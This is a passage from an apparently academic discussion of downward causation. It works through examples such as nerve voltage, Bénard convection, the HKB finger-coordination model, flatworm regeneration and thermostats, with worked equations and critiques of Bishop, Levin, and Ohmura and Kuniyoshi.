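The membrane's capacitance is about one microfarad per square centimetre, so raising the voltage V by 50 mV takes roughly 3,100 extra positive charges per square micrometre. These charges do the pushing, but which ions carry them and exactly where each one sits along the surface make almost no difference to the impulse. Woodward accepts that the field varies from place to place, but argues that once V is fixed, these variations are conditionally irrelevant to the shape of the impulse and the behaviour of the gates, so physiologists can cite V as the cause without losing anything that matters to those effects. He does not claim that a full account of the ions, if someone could produce one, would be a worse explanation.

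A reductionist can agree with all of this. Voltage is a physical quantity, and the positions of the charges determine it by the ordinary laws of electricity. The impulse requires no new force and no exception to causal closure, so it doesn't support Sperry's view that mental properties act by laws of their own. But like Block's example of cancer, it counts against the exclusion principle. If that principle were true, physiologists would have to deny that raising the voltage opens the channels, which is one of the best-tested causal claims in their science.

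The student's intention may resemble a voltage in that many small states would fix it at each moment, and it could still affect her muscles a little later. But physicists know how to calculate a voltage from charges, measure it and hold it constant, whereas nobody can yet calculate an intention from the states of individual neurons, or hold one constant while changing the neurons that realize it.

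## Collective patterns that restrict their parts

The voltage across a nerve membrane and the channels in it are distinct enough for an experimenter to set one and watch the other. Some collective patterns are much harder to separate from their parts. An eddy is only moving water, yet any water that drifts into it has to go around. Sperry used the eddy only as a comparison for the mind. Bishop (2006), in *Downward Causation in Fluid Convection*, proposes the rolling motion of a heated fluid as a better example. He considers it far less speculative than the usual cases in the philosophy of mind, and we can check claims about it because physicists know the equations.

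### A fluid heated from below

When a thin layer of water between two horizontal plates is heated from below, the water at the bottom expands, becomes lighter than the water above it and tends to rise. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, slows the rising water, which also loses buoyancy as it gives up heat to its cooler surroundings. If the plates differ only slightly in temperature, the water stays still and heat passes upwards by conduction. At a critical difference, buoyancy overcomes friction and heat loss, and the whole layer begins to turn over in parallel rolls, known as Bénard cells. According to *Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances*, this is the most thoroughly studied self-organizing system.

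The balance between these effects depends on the Rayleigh number:

Ra = 9.8 αΔT L³ / νκ

Here 9.8 is the strength of gravity in metres per second squared, α is how much the fluid expands per degree, ΔT is the temperature difference, L is the depth, ν is the viscosity and κ is how fast heat spreads through the fluid. Between rigid plates, rolls appear when Ra passes about 1,708. In water 5 millimetres deep at room temperature, this happens at a temperature difference of about 1 °C. Doubling the depth reduces the required difference to an eighth.

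A fluid element is a volume much smaller than a roll that still contains an enormous number of molecules. Below the critical temperature difference, an element can stay where it is, and it comes to rest again if disturbed. Above it, the element can't stay still, because the smallest disturbance grows. It can travel in a loop, up with the warm stream, sideways under the top plate and down with the cool stream, but it can't sink through the middle of a rising stream. The rolls restrict single molecules much less. Water molecules move in all directions at hundreds of metres per second, and just above the critical point the rolls add an average drift of a fraction of a millimetre per second.

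Neighbouring rolls turn in opposite directions, and the laws of motion allow either arrangement and its mirror image equally. McKenzie points out that the container's boundaries also help to determine whether the cells exist and what form they take.

### Slow variables and fast ones

Hermann Haken, a physicist at Stuttgart who worked on the theory of lasers, developed a general account of such changes, which he called synergetics. It describes the state of a system as a sum of many patterns, or modes, each with its own strength. Below the critical point, every mode dies away. Just above it, one mode or a few begin to grow slowly, while the others would still die away quickly if left alone. The strengths of the slow modes are the order parameters. *Nonlinear Equations. The Slaving Principle* shows how to eliminate most of the other variables near a critical point. The order parameters determine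 the values of those variables, or "enslave" them, in Haken's term.

Two variables are enough to show how this works:

du/dt = eu − us

ds/dt = −gs + u²

We can think of u as the strength of the rolls and s as how far they have evened out the temperature of the water. The rolls grow at a rate e. They carry warm water up and cool water down, which increases s and so weakens the buoyancy that drives the rolls. If the rolls stopped, s would decay at a rate g as conduction restored the original temperatures.

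When g is much larger than e, s settles before u has changed much, so we can treat ds/dt as zero. This gives s ≈ u²/g, and putting that into the equation for u gives

du/dt = eu − u³/g

This leaves one equation instead of two. With e = 0.1 and g = 10, the rolls stop growing when u² = eg = 1, so the system settles at u = 1 and s = 0.1. It can equally well settle at u = −1, with every roll turning the other way.

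The slow variable, u, governs the fast one, s, in the sense that after any disturbance s quickly goes to the value that fits u, while u barely moves towards a value that would fit s. If s is raised from 0.1 to 0.5 in the settled system, almost all of the disturbance is gone after half a unit of time, and u has fallen by only about 4%. If u is halved instead, s drops to roughly a quarter of its old value within about half a unit. It then rises again only as fast as u does, which takes more than 15 units.

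This is a difference in speed, and influence still runs both ways between u and s. If someone held s at zero, the rolls would grow without limit. Chapman's lecture notes, *PX391 Nonlinearity, Chaos, Complexity*, compare the fast variables to tourists who follow their guide, but here s also limits u. Haken (2017), in *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?*, calls this mutual dependence "circular causality".

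Both u and s describe the whole layer of water, so slaving in this example is a relation between two large-scale variables, not between a whole and its parts. *Discrete Dynamics of Complex Systems* makes the stronger suggestion that anyone who knows the order parameters may deduce how the individual parts behave. In a heated fluid, one can roughly deduce the average flow at each point from u, but not the path of a molecule. In a laser, the fast variables describe atoms, and the slow variable is the strength of the light wave the atoms produce together. But the light doesn't consist of atoms, so this isn't a whole acting on its parts either.

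The principle also requires a wide gap between fast and slow timescales, and Kelso, Ding and Schöner (1992) doubt that living things always have such a gap in *Dynamic Pattern Formation*. A neuron combines its inputs over about 10 milliseconds, and a person can react with the whole body in about 100. If g is only ten times e in the equations above, s recovers from a disturbance less than three times as fast as u, so it makes little sense to say that s simply follows u.

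### Two fingers

In most biological systems nobody knows the equations for the parts, so Kelso and colleagues recommend finding the order parameter by experiment, at a point where one pattern changes to another. Scott Kelso had done this with people's index fingers. In *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination* (2021), he recalls wanting a human equivalent of a pony's change from a trot to a gallop.

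Participants moved both fingers back and forth in a steady rhythm and then sped up. In the in-phase pattern, both fingers flex at the same time. In the anti-phase pattern, one flexes while the other extends, so that both point left and then both point right. People who began in phase could keep that pattern at every speed, but those who began in anti-phase switched to moving in phase at a critical speed, without being told to. Fine wire electrodes in the muscles recorded the same switch.

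The order parameter here is the relative phase φ, the difference between the points that the two fingers have reached in their cycles. It is 0° in phase and 180° in anti-phase. In the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model, published in 1985,

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b measure how strongly the fingers affect each other. As *Entrainment and motor emulation approaches to joint action* explains, the model represents slow movement by a high value of a single parameter, the ratio b/a, and the ratio falls as the fingers speed up. Both patterns are steady states, because dφ/dt is zero at 0° and at 180°. To find out whether they are stable, we can work out what happens to a small error in φ. It shrinks at a rate 4b + a near 0° and 4b − a near 180°. The in-phase pattern is therefore always stable, and the anti-phase pattern is stable only while b/a is above ¼. With a = 1, the times for an error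 to shrink by 63% are:

| b/a | In phase | Anti-phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slow) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 0.26 | 0.49 | 25 |
| 0.2 (fast) | 0.56 | never: the error grows |

The model thus predicts three effects besides the switch, which its inventors already knew about. As participants approach the critical speed, their fingers should take longer and longer to return to anti-phase after a push. The relative phase should also wander more, because the pull back towards 180° gets weaker. When participants slow down again, they should stay in phase, since that pattern never lost its stability.

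Experimenters looked for these effects and found them. Buchanan, Kelso and colleagues (1997) list several experiments in which relative phase fluctuated more before the switch, and several in which it recovered more slowly. They conclude that people switch because the old pattern loses its stability. This seems right, because we would have no reason to expect either effect if a motor programme in the brain simply changed plan at a set speed. Kelso also cites a study of nine species of mammals and birds in which the animals changed gait when their coordination became too variable, and energy savings did not predict when they changed.

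*Movement coordination* (2009) calls the HKB model probably the most extensively tested quantitative model of human movement. However, Cass and Hogan (2021), in *Two dimensionless parameters and a mechanical analogue for the HKB model*, showed that for biologically realistic settings the model predicts much behaviour that nobody has yet observed, so either experimenters have missed it or the model needs changing.

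When we say that the pattern pulls the left finger back into line, we are describing how the left finger responds to the position of the right finger. The relative phase, φ, is one finger's position in its cycle minus the other's, so fixing both positions also fixes φ. Kelso notes that the equation for φ can be derived from two oscillators, one for each finger, that affect each other.

### A description or a cause?

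Schmietendorf frames the dispute using the philosopher Achim Stephan's distinction between two readings of the slaving principle. On the descriptive reading, the principle means only that a few variables can represent a system's large-scale behaviour. On the causal reading, whatever those variables represent determines what the parts do. Stephan thought it a fallacy to infer the second from the first without further argument. The finger experiments, for example, are good evidence that φ captures the coordination of two hands, but the equation could be just as accurate if φ were only a convenient summary.

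A model of an audience that begins to clap in unison, based on work by Yoshiki Kuramoto, shows how close the two readings are. Each of N people has a natural clapping rate ωᵢ and adjusts it according to everyone else's position θⱼ in the clapping cycle. Person i's rate is

ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where K is the strength of the influence. Now let r be the degree of unison, from 0 for an even spread of claps to 1 for perfect unison, and let ψ be the average position. By algebra alone, the same rate is

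ωᵢ + K r sin(ψ − θᵢ)

The first expression has terms only for individual people, while in the second each person seems to follow the crowd as a whole. Both always give the same number, so no experiment could support one over the other. The first also shows that nobody affects her own rate through the crowd, because the term for her effect on herself is the sine of zero, which is zero.

So the crowd doesn't add an influence to those of the people in it, since that would count the same influence twice. But r and ψ can still be causes in a more modest sense. Any rearrangement of the other people that keeps r and ψ the same also keeps this person's rate the same, so r and ψ meet Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance for what she does next. On his view, they are causes of her next clap, even though we could have listed the people instead.

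Schmietendorf finds much the same position in Mark Bedau's account of weak emergence. Bedau assumes that the state of the whole at any moment reduces to the states of its parts, and that explicit rules fix how each part changes. A macro-level cause is then many micro-level causes combined. It affects the parts only at a later time, so the causation isn't circular. It also can't compete with the micro-level causes, because it consists of them. Synergetics fits this account well because it starts from equations that describe the parts completely.

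Schmietendorf adds that such patterns are weakly emergent only if no one can derive them from the parts by a shortcut. She argues that order-parameter equations are not shortcuts in Bedau's sense, because they leave out most of the detail. They do leave out the path of each fluid element. But physicists can calculate the critical Rayleigh number on paper, so the onset of the rolls may be too easy to derive to be weakly emergent. The account of downward causation does not depend on this, because macro-level causes can consist of micro-level ones whether or not the derivation is hard.

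### Do the laws leave a gap for the pattern to fill?

Bishop goes further. *Downward Causation in Fluids?* (2008) quotes a passage in which he writes that the fluid elements are not even "sufficient to fully determine their own motions", and that the large-scale structure supplies a governing influence. Bishop (2011) returns to the example in *Fluid Convection, Constraint and Causation*, and Schmietendorf cites the published version for Bishop's claim that the cells act on their elements at the same instant.

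Bishop (2022) uses the term "contextual emergence" for his general view that the laws of the parts are not enough without a context. *Contextual Emergence* lists what convection needs besides the laws of particle physics, including a particular fluid, a space for it to occupy, and a temperature difference in the presence of gravity. Lasers are another of his examples. Einstein worked out in 1916 and 1917 that one photon could set off a cascade of others, but a laser also needs a supply of excited atoms and a cavity that traps the light. No law of physics guarantees that anyone will build a laser.

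This is true, but the claim that the lower level is not sufficient can mean two things. The first is that the *laws* alone don't determine what happens. Nobody disputes this, and as with the nerve fibre, the starting state and boundary conditions that complete the laws can themselves be facts about particles. The second is that even the laws, the complete micro-state and the boundaries together don't fully determine what happens. Only then would the rolls have something left to determine. Bishop's remark about the elements' own motions seems to require this second claim, but his examples support only the first.

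The equations of synergetics leave no such gap, because they determine how every variable changes given the present state and the boundary conditions. Schmietendorf therefore thinks that Bishop and synergetics start from different premises, although Bishop cites enslavement to support his view. Bishop rejects causal closure, so the standard objection, which assumes closure, cannot refute him. But he still needs to give a reason to believe the gap exists, and Schmietendorf considers it speculative that large-scale constraints would fill it exactly without overriding the laws of the parts.

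The best place to look for a gap is the critical point. If u is exactly zero in the pair of equations above, it stays at zero, so something has to push the fluid towards one direction of rotation or the other. Kelso and colleagues include random forces in their general equation for this reason. But those forces represent the many small processes that the large-scale variables leave out, and they set the direction before any rolls exist. So the pattern can't determine the outcome, even where the large-scale equation leaves it open.

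Bishop also argues that nonlinear systems need a global description, because their parts can't be characterized without the larger structure. In the discussion under *Examples of downward causation?*, a blog post on his paper, Mike Wiest replied that the equations for convection are entirely local. He meant that what happens at a point depends only on conditions right next to it, and the walls act only on the fluid that touches them. This holds for real water, but not strictly for the usual equations, which treat the fluid as incompressible and so make the pressure at each point depend on the flow everywhere at the same instant. In real water, pressure changes spread at the speed of sound and cross a 5-millimetre layer in about three millionths of a second.

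### Causes and conditions

A constraint might be a cause without requiring a gap in the laws of physics. The philosopher Alicia Juarrero holds that constraints cause things by restricting what is possible, not by supplying energy. *Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure* illustrates her view with a pipe that limits the path of water but does not "push" it. This is wrong as physics, because water turns a corner in a pipe only when the wall presses on it. The water also presses back, which is why engineers anchor large water mains at the bends. A rigid pipe doesn't give the water energy, but it is still an ordinary cause that acts by contact. It seems to be a different kind of cause only because it stays the same while the water moves.

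*The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) states that "constraints act as causes", since what happens at one level depends on constraints set by conditions at another. Interventionism can accept this for many constraints. We usually say that a spark caused a fire and that oxygen was only a condition, but on Woodward's view both are causes, because changing either would have changed the outcome. Likewise, the depth of a layer of water is a cause of its rolling, because changing the depth changes how the water rolls.

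Bishop's list of constraints is more varied than this. According to Schmietendorf, it includes walls, gravity and the exchange of energy, but also symmetries, conservation laws and the Bénard cells themselves. An experimenter can change the walls or the heating but can't switch off the conservation of energy, so conservation of energy doesn't count as a cause in this sense. The cells do count as a cause of the elements' later motion, because starting the layer rolling in the opposite direction would leave most elements moving differently a second later. They don't count as a cause of the elements' present motion, because there they fail Woodward's test of independent fixability, as a voltage does with the charges that make it up.

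Bishop replies by appealing to form as a kind of cause, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* also allows form to act either at the same time as its effect, when the form is unchanging, or over time, when it responds to conditions. Simultaneous action is not a problem for a dish, whose walls were there a moment ago and would still be there without the water, but the cells would not exist without the water.

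The simultaneous relation may be better called determination than causation. *Classifying Dependencies* (2020) proposes distinguishing causation from this kind of dependence, which philosophers call grounding, by the principle that connects the two things. The meaning of "cell" connects a cell with the present motion of its elements, while the laws of motion connect the elements now with the elements a second later. On this test, only the second connection looks like causation.

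Carl Gillett also takes the simultaneous relation to be non-causal, but he thinks it runs downwards. According to Glennan, Gillett argues in his essay that a whole shapes the roles of its parts, giving them powers they would otherwise lack. If this were true of convection, a fluid element in a convection cell should respond differently from one elsewhere with the same velocity, temperature and immediate surroundings. The equations of fluid flow contain no such difference, yet they predict the rolls very well.

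Even some of Bishop's allies avoid the word "causation". Harald Atmanspacher, who developed contextual emergence with him, writes in *Contextual emergence of mental states* (2015) that the constraint a context imposes is "sometimes misleadingly called downward causation". He means that the context tells a researcher which micro-states to group together. In one of his examples, Carsten Allefeld and colleagues used 20 electrodes to record the brain's electrical activity in people with epilepsy. To tell seizures from normal states, they looked for groups of brain states in which the activity tended to stay for a while. These groups perfectly matched the episodes visible in the recordings. The researchers' interest in seizures determined how they divided up the data but had no effect on the patients' neurons.

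Constraints can act on parts through ordinary cause and effect, as the example of skin shows. Bishop describes how hair and feather follicles come to be evenly spaced. The lower layer of an embryo's skin contracts, which bends and squeezes the layer above, and the pressure switches on the genes that build follicles. He rightly concludes that genes alone are not enough to produce the spacing. But these events happen one after another, so the example requires neither a simultaneous cause nor a gap in the laws.

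A constraint then differs from the process it limits mostly in timescale. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* defines a constraint as something that affects a process while remaining stable over the period that matters. A Bénard cell qualifies if it changes little while a fluid element goes round it. The same difference in timescale separates the slow u from the fast s in Haken's scheme. The same thing can be a constraint over a short period and a process over a longer one. An amoeba's outer membrane limits what enters and leaves the cell from one minute to the next, but the amoeba also has to keep rebuilding the membrane from the material that passes through it.

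## Control, selection and self-maintenance

A convection roll forms in any layer of fluid that is deep enough and heated strongly enough, whether or not the roll is useful. By contrast, a termite's jaws, a thermostat and an amoeba's membrane each exist partly because of what they do. To explain why they exist, we have to mention the colony, room or cell they serve, which makes them promising candidates for downward causation.

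### Why termites have the proteins they have

Campbell (1974), in *'Downward Causation' in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems*, used the jaws of worker termites and ants as his example. According to a retelling on the website Counterbalance, he thought that an engineer with the same materials could hardly design better jaws for gnawing wood or carrying seeds. A termite's genes direct the making of proteins, and the proteins form the jaw. Campbell considered this explanation incomplete, because it leaves out why the termite has DNA for such useful jaws instead of one of the countless other possible sequences. The rest of the explanation is natural selection:

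1. Random mutations give termites slightly different DNA.
2. Different DNA leads to different proteins, and so to jaws of different shapes.
3. Colonies whose workers gnaw better get more food and leave more offspring.
4. The offspring inherit the DNA, so the proteins that make better jaws become more common.

Most worker termites never breed. The colony's king and queen pass on the genes for the workers' jaws, so the spread of those genes depends on the success of the whole colony.

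Suppose termites with a new kind of jaw leave 1% more offspring than the others. In the simplest model, the ratio of new to old then grows by a factor of 1.01 in each generation, and the new kind goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 920 generations. The calculation requires no information about proteins. Any DNA that gave the same advantage would spread at the same rate. Given how well the jaws work, further differences in DNA are therefore irrelevant to which variants spread, which satisfies Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance.

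Umerez (2016), in *Biological Organization from a Hierarchical Perspective*, notes that even people who are not strict reductionists often reject downward causation. Campbell's termite example gives them little to object to, because no whole acts on its own parts. How well jaws work in one generation affects which molecules exist in later generations, but selection does not change the proteins in a living termite. A full physical account of every termite and piece of wood would include each step, but it would be a poor way to find out why the jaws work so well.

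### A goal, an error and a correction

A thermostat has a goal value, which someone sets on a dial. A sensor registers the temperature of the room, and the difference between the goal and this temperature is the error. The error then determines how much heat the heater supplies. Most household thermostats only switch the heat on and off, but one that varies it continuously is easier to calculate with. If T is the temperature of the room, T\* the goal and T_out the temperature outside, then

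dT/dt = G(T\* − T) − k(T − T_out)

The first term is the correction, and G measures how strongly the heater responds to an error. The second term is the heat that escapes through the walls. The room settles where the two balance:

T = (G T\* + k T_out) / (G + k)

With G at 0.9 per hour and k at 0.1, the room settles at these temperatures. The last row is for a broken heater with a constant output.

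| | 0 °C outside | 10 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of 20 °C | 18 °C | 19 °C |
| Goal of 25 °C | 22.5 °C | 23.5 °C |
| Heater stuck at 1.8 °C per hour | 18 °C | 28 °C |

The controlled room's temperature depends much more on the goal, or set point, than on the weather. After an open window cools the room, 63% of the lost warmth returns within an hour of closing it. With the broken heater, the same recovery takes ten hours. Farnsworth (2025), in *How Physical Information Underlies Causation and the Emergence of Systems*, calls comparing a signal with a set point the most basic form of goal-directedness.

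In *Top-down causation and emergence*, Ellis regards goals as higher-level entities. But a thermostat's goal is a dial position or a number stored in a chip, so it is a state of one small component. The room's temperature is a better example of a higher-level cause, because a moment later it changes the state of the sensor, which is a small part of the room.

Ellis counts both selection and feedback among five types of top-down causation:

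| Type | What determines the outcome | Ellis's example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Structure, starting state and boundary conditions | A computer running a program |
| Non-adaptive information control | A fixed goal, through feedback | A thermostat; body temperature |
| Adaptive selection | Which variants suit the environment | White fur in polar bears |
| Adaptive information control | Goals that change with experience | Pavlovian conditioning |
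| Intelligent | Goals that someone chooses with the help of symbols | Building an aircraft from plans |

To show that an effect is top-down, he would change the higher-level condition and see whether lower-level events change too. He also looks for many lower-level states that would give the same higher-level result. These tests closely resemble Woodward's, and the first four types can pass them without any whole acting on its parts at the same instant.

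The fifth type is more contentious because Ellis takes it to show that abstract things have effects. He argues that the design of a jumbo jet is not any one person's brain state, since it also exists in drawings and computers, yet the aircraft would not exist without it. But a factory works from particular copies of the design. If someone destroyed every copy and all the engineers forgot the design, the factory could not build the aircraft. The example seems to show only that any copy would produce the same aircraft, which is multiple realization again.

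### Parts that keep one another in existence

A thermostat doesn't make its own sensor, whereas a cell makes most of the things that control its chemistry. The theoretical biologist Maël Montévil and the philosopher Matteo Mossio define this difference with an idea they call closure of constraints. An enzyme, like an amoeba's membrane, is a constraint that the cell has to keep renewing. It speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, but eventually it breaks down. One constraint depends on another if the second acts on the process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed when each one

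- depends on at least one other constraint in the set, and
- has at least one other constraint in the set that depends on it.

A much simplified cell shows how this works:

1. The membrane holds the cell's ingredients together, which allows the cell to build enzymes.
2. The enzymes speed up the production of fatty molecules called lipids.
3. The lipids replace worn parts of the membrane.

The membrane and the enzymes therefore depend on each other. Closure applies only to constraints, not to matter or energy, so the cell still needs food from outside. A convection roll isn't part of a closed set, because it depends on the plates and the heating but they don't depend on it.

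This is circular only in the way that the nerve impulse is. Today's membrane helps to build the enzymes that will repair it tomorrow, so nothing causes itself at a single instant. In 2013 Mossio, Leonardo Bich and Alvaro Moreno argued that closure is a distinctive causal regime, but that one can accept it without accepting that wholes act on their parts. This seems right, because at every step one part acts on the materials of another.

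A list of parts leaves out how they are arranged. Farnsworth's example is ATP synthase, a cluster of proteins that makes the cell's main fuel. The proteins' relative positions and orientations form a physical pattern that no single protein has. For Farnsworth, physical causation is the action of forces within the limits set by such patterns, so a higher-level pattern can affect what happens without adding a force.

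### Two-headed worms

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. If someone cuts off the head and tail, the middle piece normally grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, suspects that a pattern of voltages across the body helps determine which grows where. Many cells besides neurons keep a voltage across their membranes, and channels called gap junctions let ions pass directly between neighboring cells.

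In 2017, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms. They kept the middle pieces in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, for the first three days and then moved them to plain water. Three weeks after the cut, 25% of nearly 600 worms had two heads, 72% looked normal and the rest had no eyes. The researchers then cut the worms again:

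| Worms | Treatment after the new cut | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with two heads | Water | 100% grew two heads |
| 155 that looked normal | Water | 23% grew two heads |
| 102 with two heads | A drug that makes cells more negative inside | 34% grew one head |
| 102 with two heads | The drug's solvent alone | 100% grew two heads |
| 100 that looked normal | The drug | 1% grew two heads |

The second row is the most surprising, because these worms had seemed unaffected by octanol. The worms that the drug restored to one head stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting.

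Octanol leaves the tissues within a day, and according to *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, a 2015 study of another planarian, it doesn't alter gene sequences. Durant and colleagues compared untreated worms with treated ones that only looked normal, and found no difference in the arrangement of stem cells or in the genes they checked. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the worms that later grew two heads already had head-like voltages in their tails.

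Octanol blocks gap junctions, which pass small molecules as well as electrical current, so its effect might not come from the change in voltage. The drug in the table is better evidence because it changes the voltage by blocking an ion pump instead, and it had the effect the voltage hypothesis predicted. The dye reaches only about the outermost 50 micrometres of a worm, so it can't show whether deeper cells have the same pattern. The experiments are good evidence that the genome alone does not determine the body plan and that a large-scale voltage pattern helps determine it.

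All of these octanol experiments come from Levin's laboratory, so an independent repetition would be valuable. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* (2025) reports a contrasting result in another kind of flatworm, a microscopic one that sometimes grows an extra head without treatment. None of the progeny of six two-headed worms had two heads. Whether the change persists may depend on the species or on how the second head arose.

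Factors other than voltage also matter. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, 2019), a study from Levin's own laboratory, lists several genes whose suppression also produces two heads. In the study's model, the direction in which nerve fibres transport signalling molecules sets the head–tail axis.

Two other laboratories are tracing what determines whether a wound grows a head or a tail to muscle cells. After a cut, muscle near a forward-facing wound switches on a gene called *notum*, which leads to a head. In *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians*, Miliard, Moreno and colleagues (2025) suppressed another gene, *egal-1*. This switched on *notum* at rear-facing wounds too, yet the worms still grew normal tails there. In *Planarian microtubules form a network within muscle and regulate injury-induced genes*,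 Anderson and Petersen (2025) used a drug to break down microtubules, which are filaments inside the cell. A low dose raised *notum* at rear-facing wounds, while higher doses kept both *notum* and *wnt1*, a gene that promotes tails, from switching on.

Neither laboratory was testing the octanol result, and Miliard and colleagues consider the core mechanism unresolved. Their findings may be compatible with Levin's, because a voltage pattern would presumably have to act through genes like these to build a head. Durant and colleagues have some evidence that it does. They applied octanol two days after the cut, when a tail gene was already active at the rear, and the gene's activity faded or disappeared in six of ten worms.

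### Do non-physical patterns shape bodies?

In an earlier paper, *Darwin's agential materials*, Levin explained the two-headed worms in physical terms. The genome specifies the ion channels, the channels form an electrical circuit, and a brief treatment switches the circuit to a different stable state. In *Looking for keys in model organisms*, Rorot (2026) points out that Levin also treats the cells as processing information, a reading that rests partly on stipulation and partly on the experiments.

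Levin (2026), in *Ingressing Minds*, goes much further. He proposes that a space of non-physical patterns, which includes mathematical truths, shapes physical things, including organisms and machines. He suggests that some of these patterns are kinds of minds, and that a mind relates to its body as mathematical facts relate to physics. In the blog post *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he writes that "we are the patterns, ingressing into physical bodies", and acknowledges that such dualist models are very much out of favour.

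Levin asks where newly engineered organisms get their forms and behaviour, given that they have no history of selection. But order can arise without selection, as with the glider in the Game of Life, which follows from the rule for the cells. Levin could reply that this supports him, since a mathematical fact explains the glider. But explaining something is different from acting on it, and nobody can intervene on a mathematical truth to see what else would change. Levin also describes an algorithm as a non-physical thing that controls how electrons flow. Yet a programmer changes what a computer does by changing the physical states of its memory, and those states direct the electrons.

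The worm experiments do not support the proposal. The worms had the same genome but differed in a measurable voltage, and changing that voltage with a drug changed the body plan. Non-physical patterns would have support if worms in exactly the same physical state and surroundings regenerated differently, in a way that physical laws did not allow. The unpredictable split after octanol is not evidence of this, because nobody has shown that the pieces started in the same state. If the patterns never make matter move differently from how physics implies, they may help explain what bodies do, but they are not additional causes.

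### An error defined over whole modules

The thermostat's goal comes from whoever turns the dial. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism*, look for a goal that belongs to the brain as a whole. They assume that the brain contains modules, each a network of neurons that turns an input into an output, so that each module is a mathematical function. The goal is a relation between modules. For example, applying module f₁ and then f₂ should give the same result as applying them in the opposite order. For an input x, the error is

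E = [f₁(f₂(x)) − f₂(f₁(x))]²

Neither module has this error by itself. The strength W of each connection inside the modules then changes by

ΔW = −η ∂E/∂W

The derivative measures how fast the error would grow if that connection became slightly stronger, and η sets the size of the correction. Each connection therefore changes in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose one module adds 1 to a number and the other multiplies it by W, which starts at 3. Adding first gives 3x + 3 and multiplying first gives 3x + 1. These differ by 2 whatever x is, so the squared error is 4. The derivative of the error with respect to W is 2(W − 1), which is also 4. With η at 0.1, W falls by 0.4 to 2.6 and the error falls to 2.56. Further corrections bring W towards 1, where the order no longer matters.

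Ohmura and Kuniyoshi tested the idea on an artificial network that learned to turn one picture of a coloured letter into another by replacing two sets of features. The median error was 0.000176 when training penalised results that depended on the order of replacement, and 0.056, about 300 times as large, when it did not. This shows that the method works, but the reduction is expected because the network was trained to reduce this error.

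Ohmura and Kuniyoshi argue that their model avoids Kim's exclusion argument. Kim considered a single higher-level property that acts directly on its base, whereas in their model the system registers an error at the level of modules and then, in a separate event, the neurons correct their own connections. They add that the equation for the error cannot be written at the level of neurons and synapses alone.

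The update rule counts against this last claim. A computer can calculate how E changes with each connection only because E is a function of the connections. Someone who knew every connection strength, every input and the correction procedure could predict each change without mentioning modules. The delay between error and correction removes any circularity, but the exclusion argument still applies, as it did to the student's intention.

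In the simulation, a training program outside both modules computes the error by comparing the two results, then adjusts the connections. In a brain, other neurons would presumably have to obtain both results, compare them and send a correction to the right synapses. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi do not count control as whole-to-part causation when the higher and lower levels are different physical things, as when the motor cortex controls a muscle. By their standard, an error signal from a separate circuit is not whole-to-part causation.

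They concede that changing the equation would take additional circuits outside the whole–part hierarchy. This seriously weakens their case, because they identify the higher-level cause with a change in the equation. They do not explain how a brain would arrive at a particular equation, and in the simulation the researchers chose it. They also have no evidence that living brains work this way. Still, the relation between modules could be a higher-level cause in Woodward's sense, since many sets of connections satisfy it and requiring a different relation would change the connections.

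William Bechtel describes such cases more simply, in terms of control. One mechanism does some work, and another measures something and adjusts the first in response. For example, when blood sugar rises, cells in the pancreas release insulin, which makes muscle cells take up more sugar. The pancreas is "above" the muscle only in the sense that it controls the muscle, since muscle cells aren't parts of the pancreas. This fits the same-level account of causation that Bechtel developed with Craver. It also allows several controllers to act on one mechanism, or on each other, with none at the top.

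Bechtel's description fits the thermostat and probably the Ohmura–Kuniyoshi model, but fits the flatworms less well. Nobody has found a separate controller that stores the number of heads, and the voltage pattern seems to be a state of the same tissue that regrows. In this respect the worm is more like the nerve membrane, where many channels together produce a voltage that affects what each channel does next.

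## Measuring causal work at different scales

In the studies of flatworms and the nerve membrane, biologists chose a large-scale variable, the voltage, and tested whether changing it changed anything else. Since 2013, several groups have instead tried to find the important variables by calculation. They start from a system's complete rules, or from recordings of it, and use information theory to compare ways of grouping its states. If this worked, it could settle part of the dispute about higher-level causes.

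### Setting every state equally often

The best-known measure is effective information, or EI. It is the amount of information that a system's starting state would give about its next state if an experimenter put the system into each of its states equally often. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi used EI to compare scales in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013).

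A system with four states illustrates this. If it starts in state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random among those three, and if it starts in state 4, it stays there.

| Now | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 2 next | Chance of 3 next | Chance of 4 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| 2 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| 3 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so its uncertainty is 2 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Learning that the system started in state 4 removes all the uncertainty, but learning that it started in state 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely next states, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The system starts in one of those three states three-quarters of the time, so on average 1.19 bits remain. The EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81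 bits.

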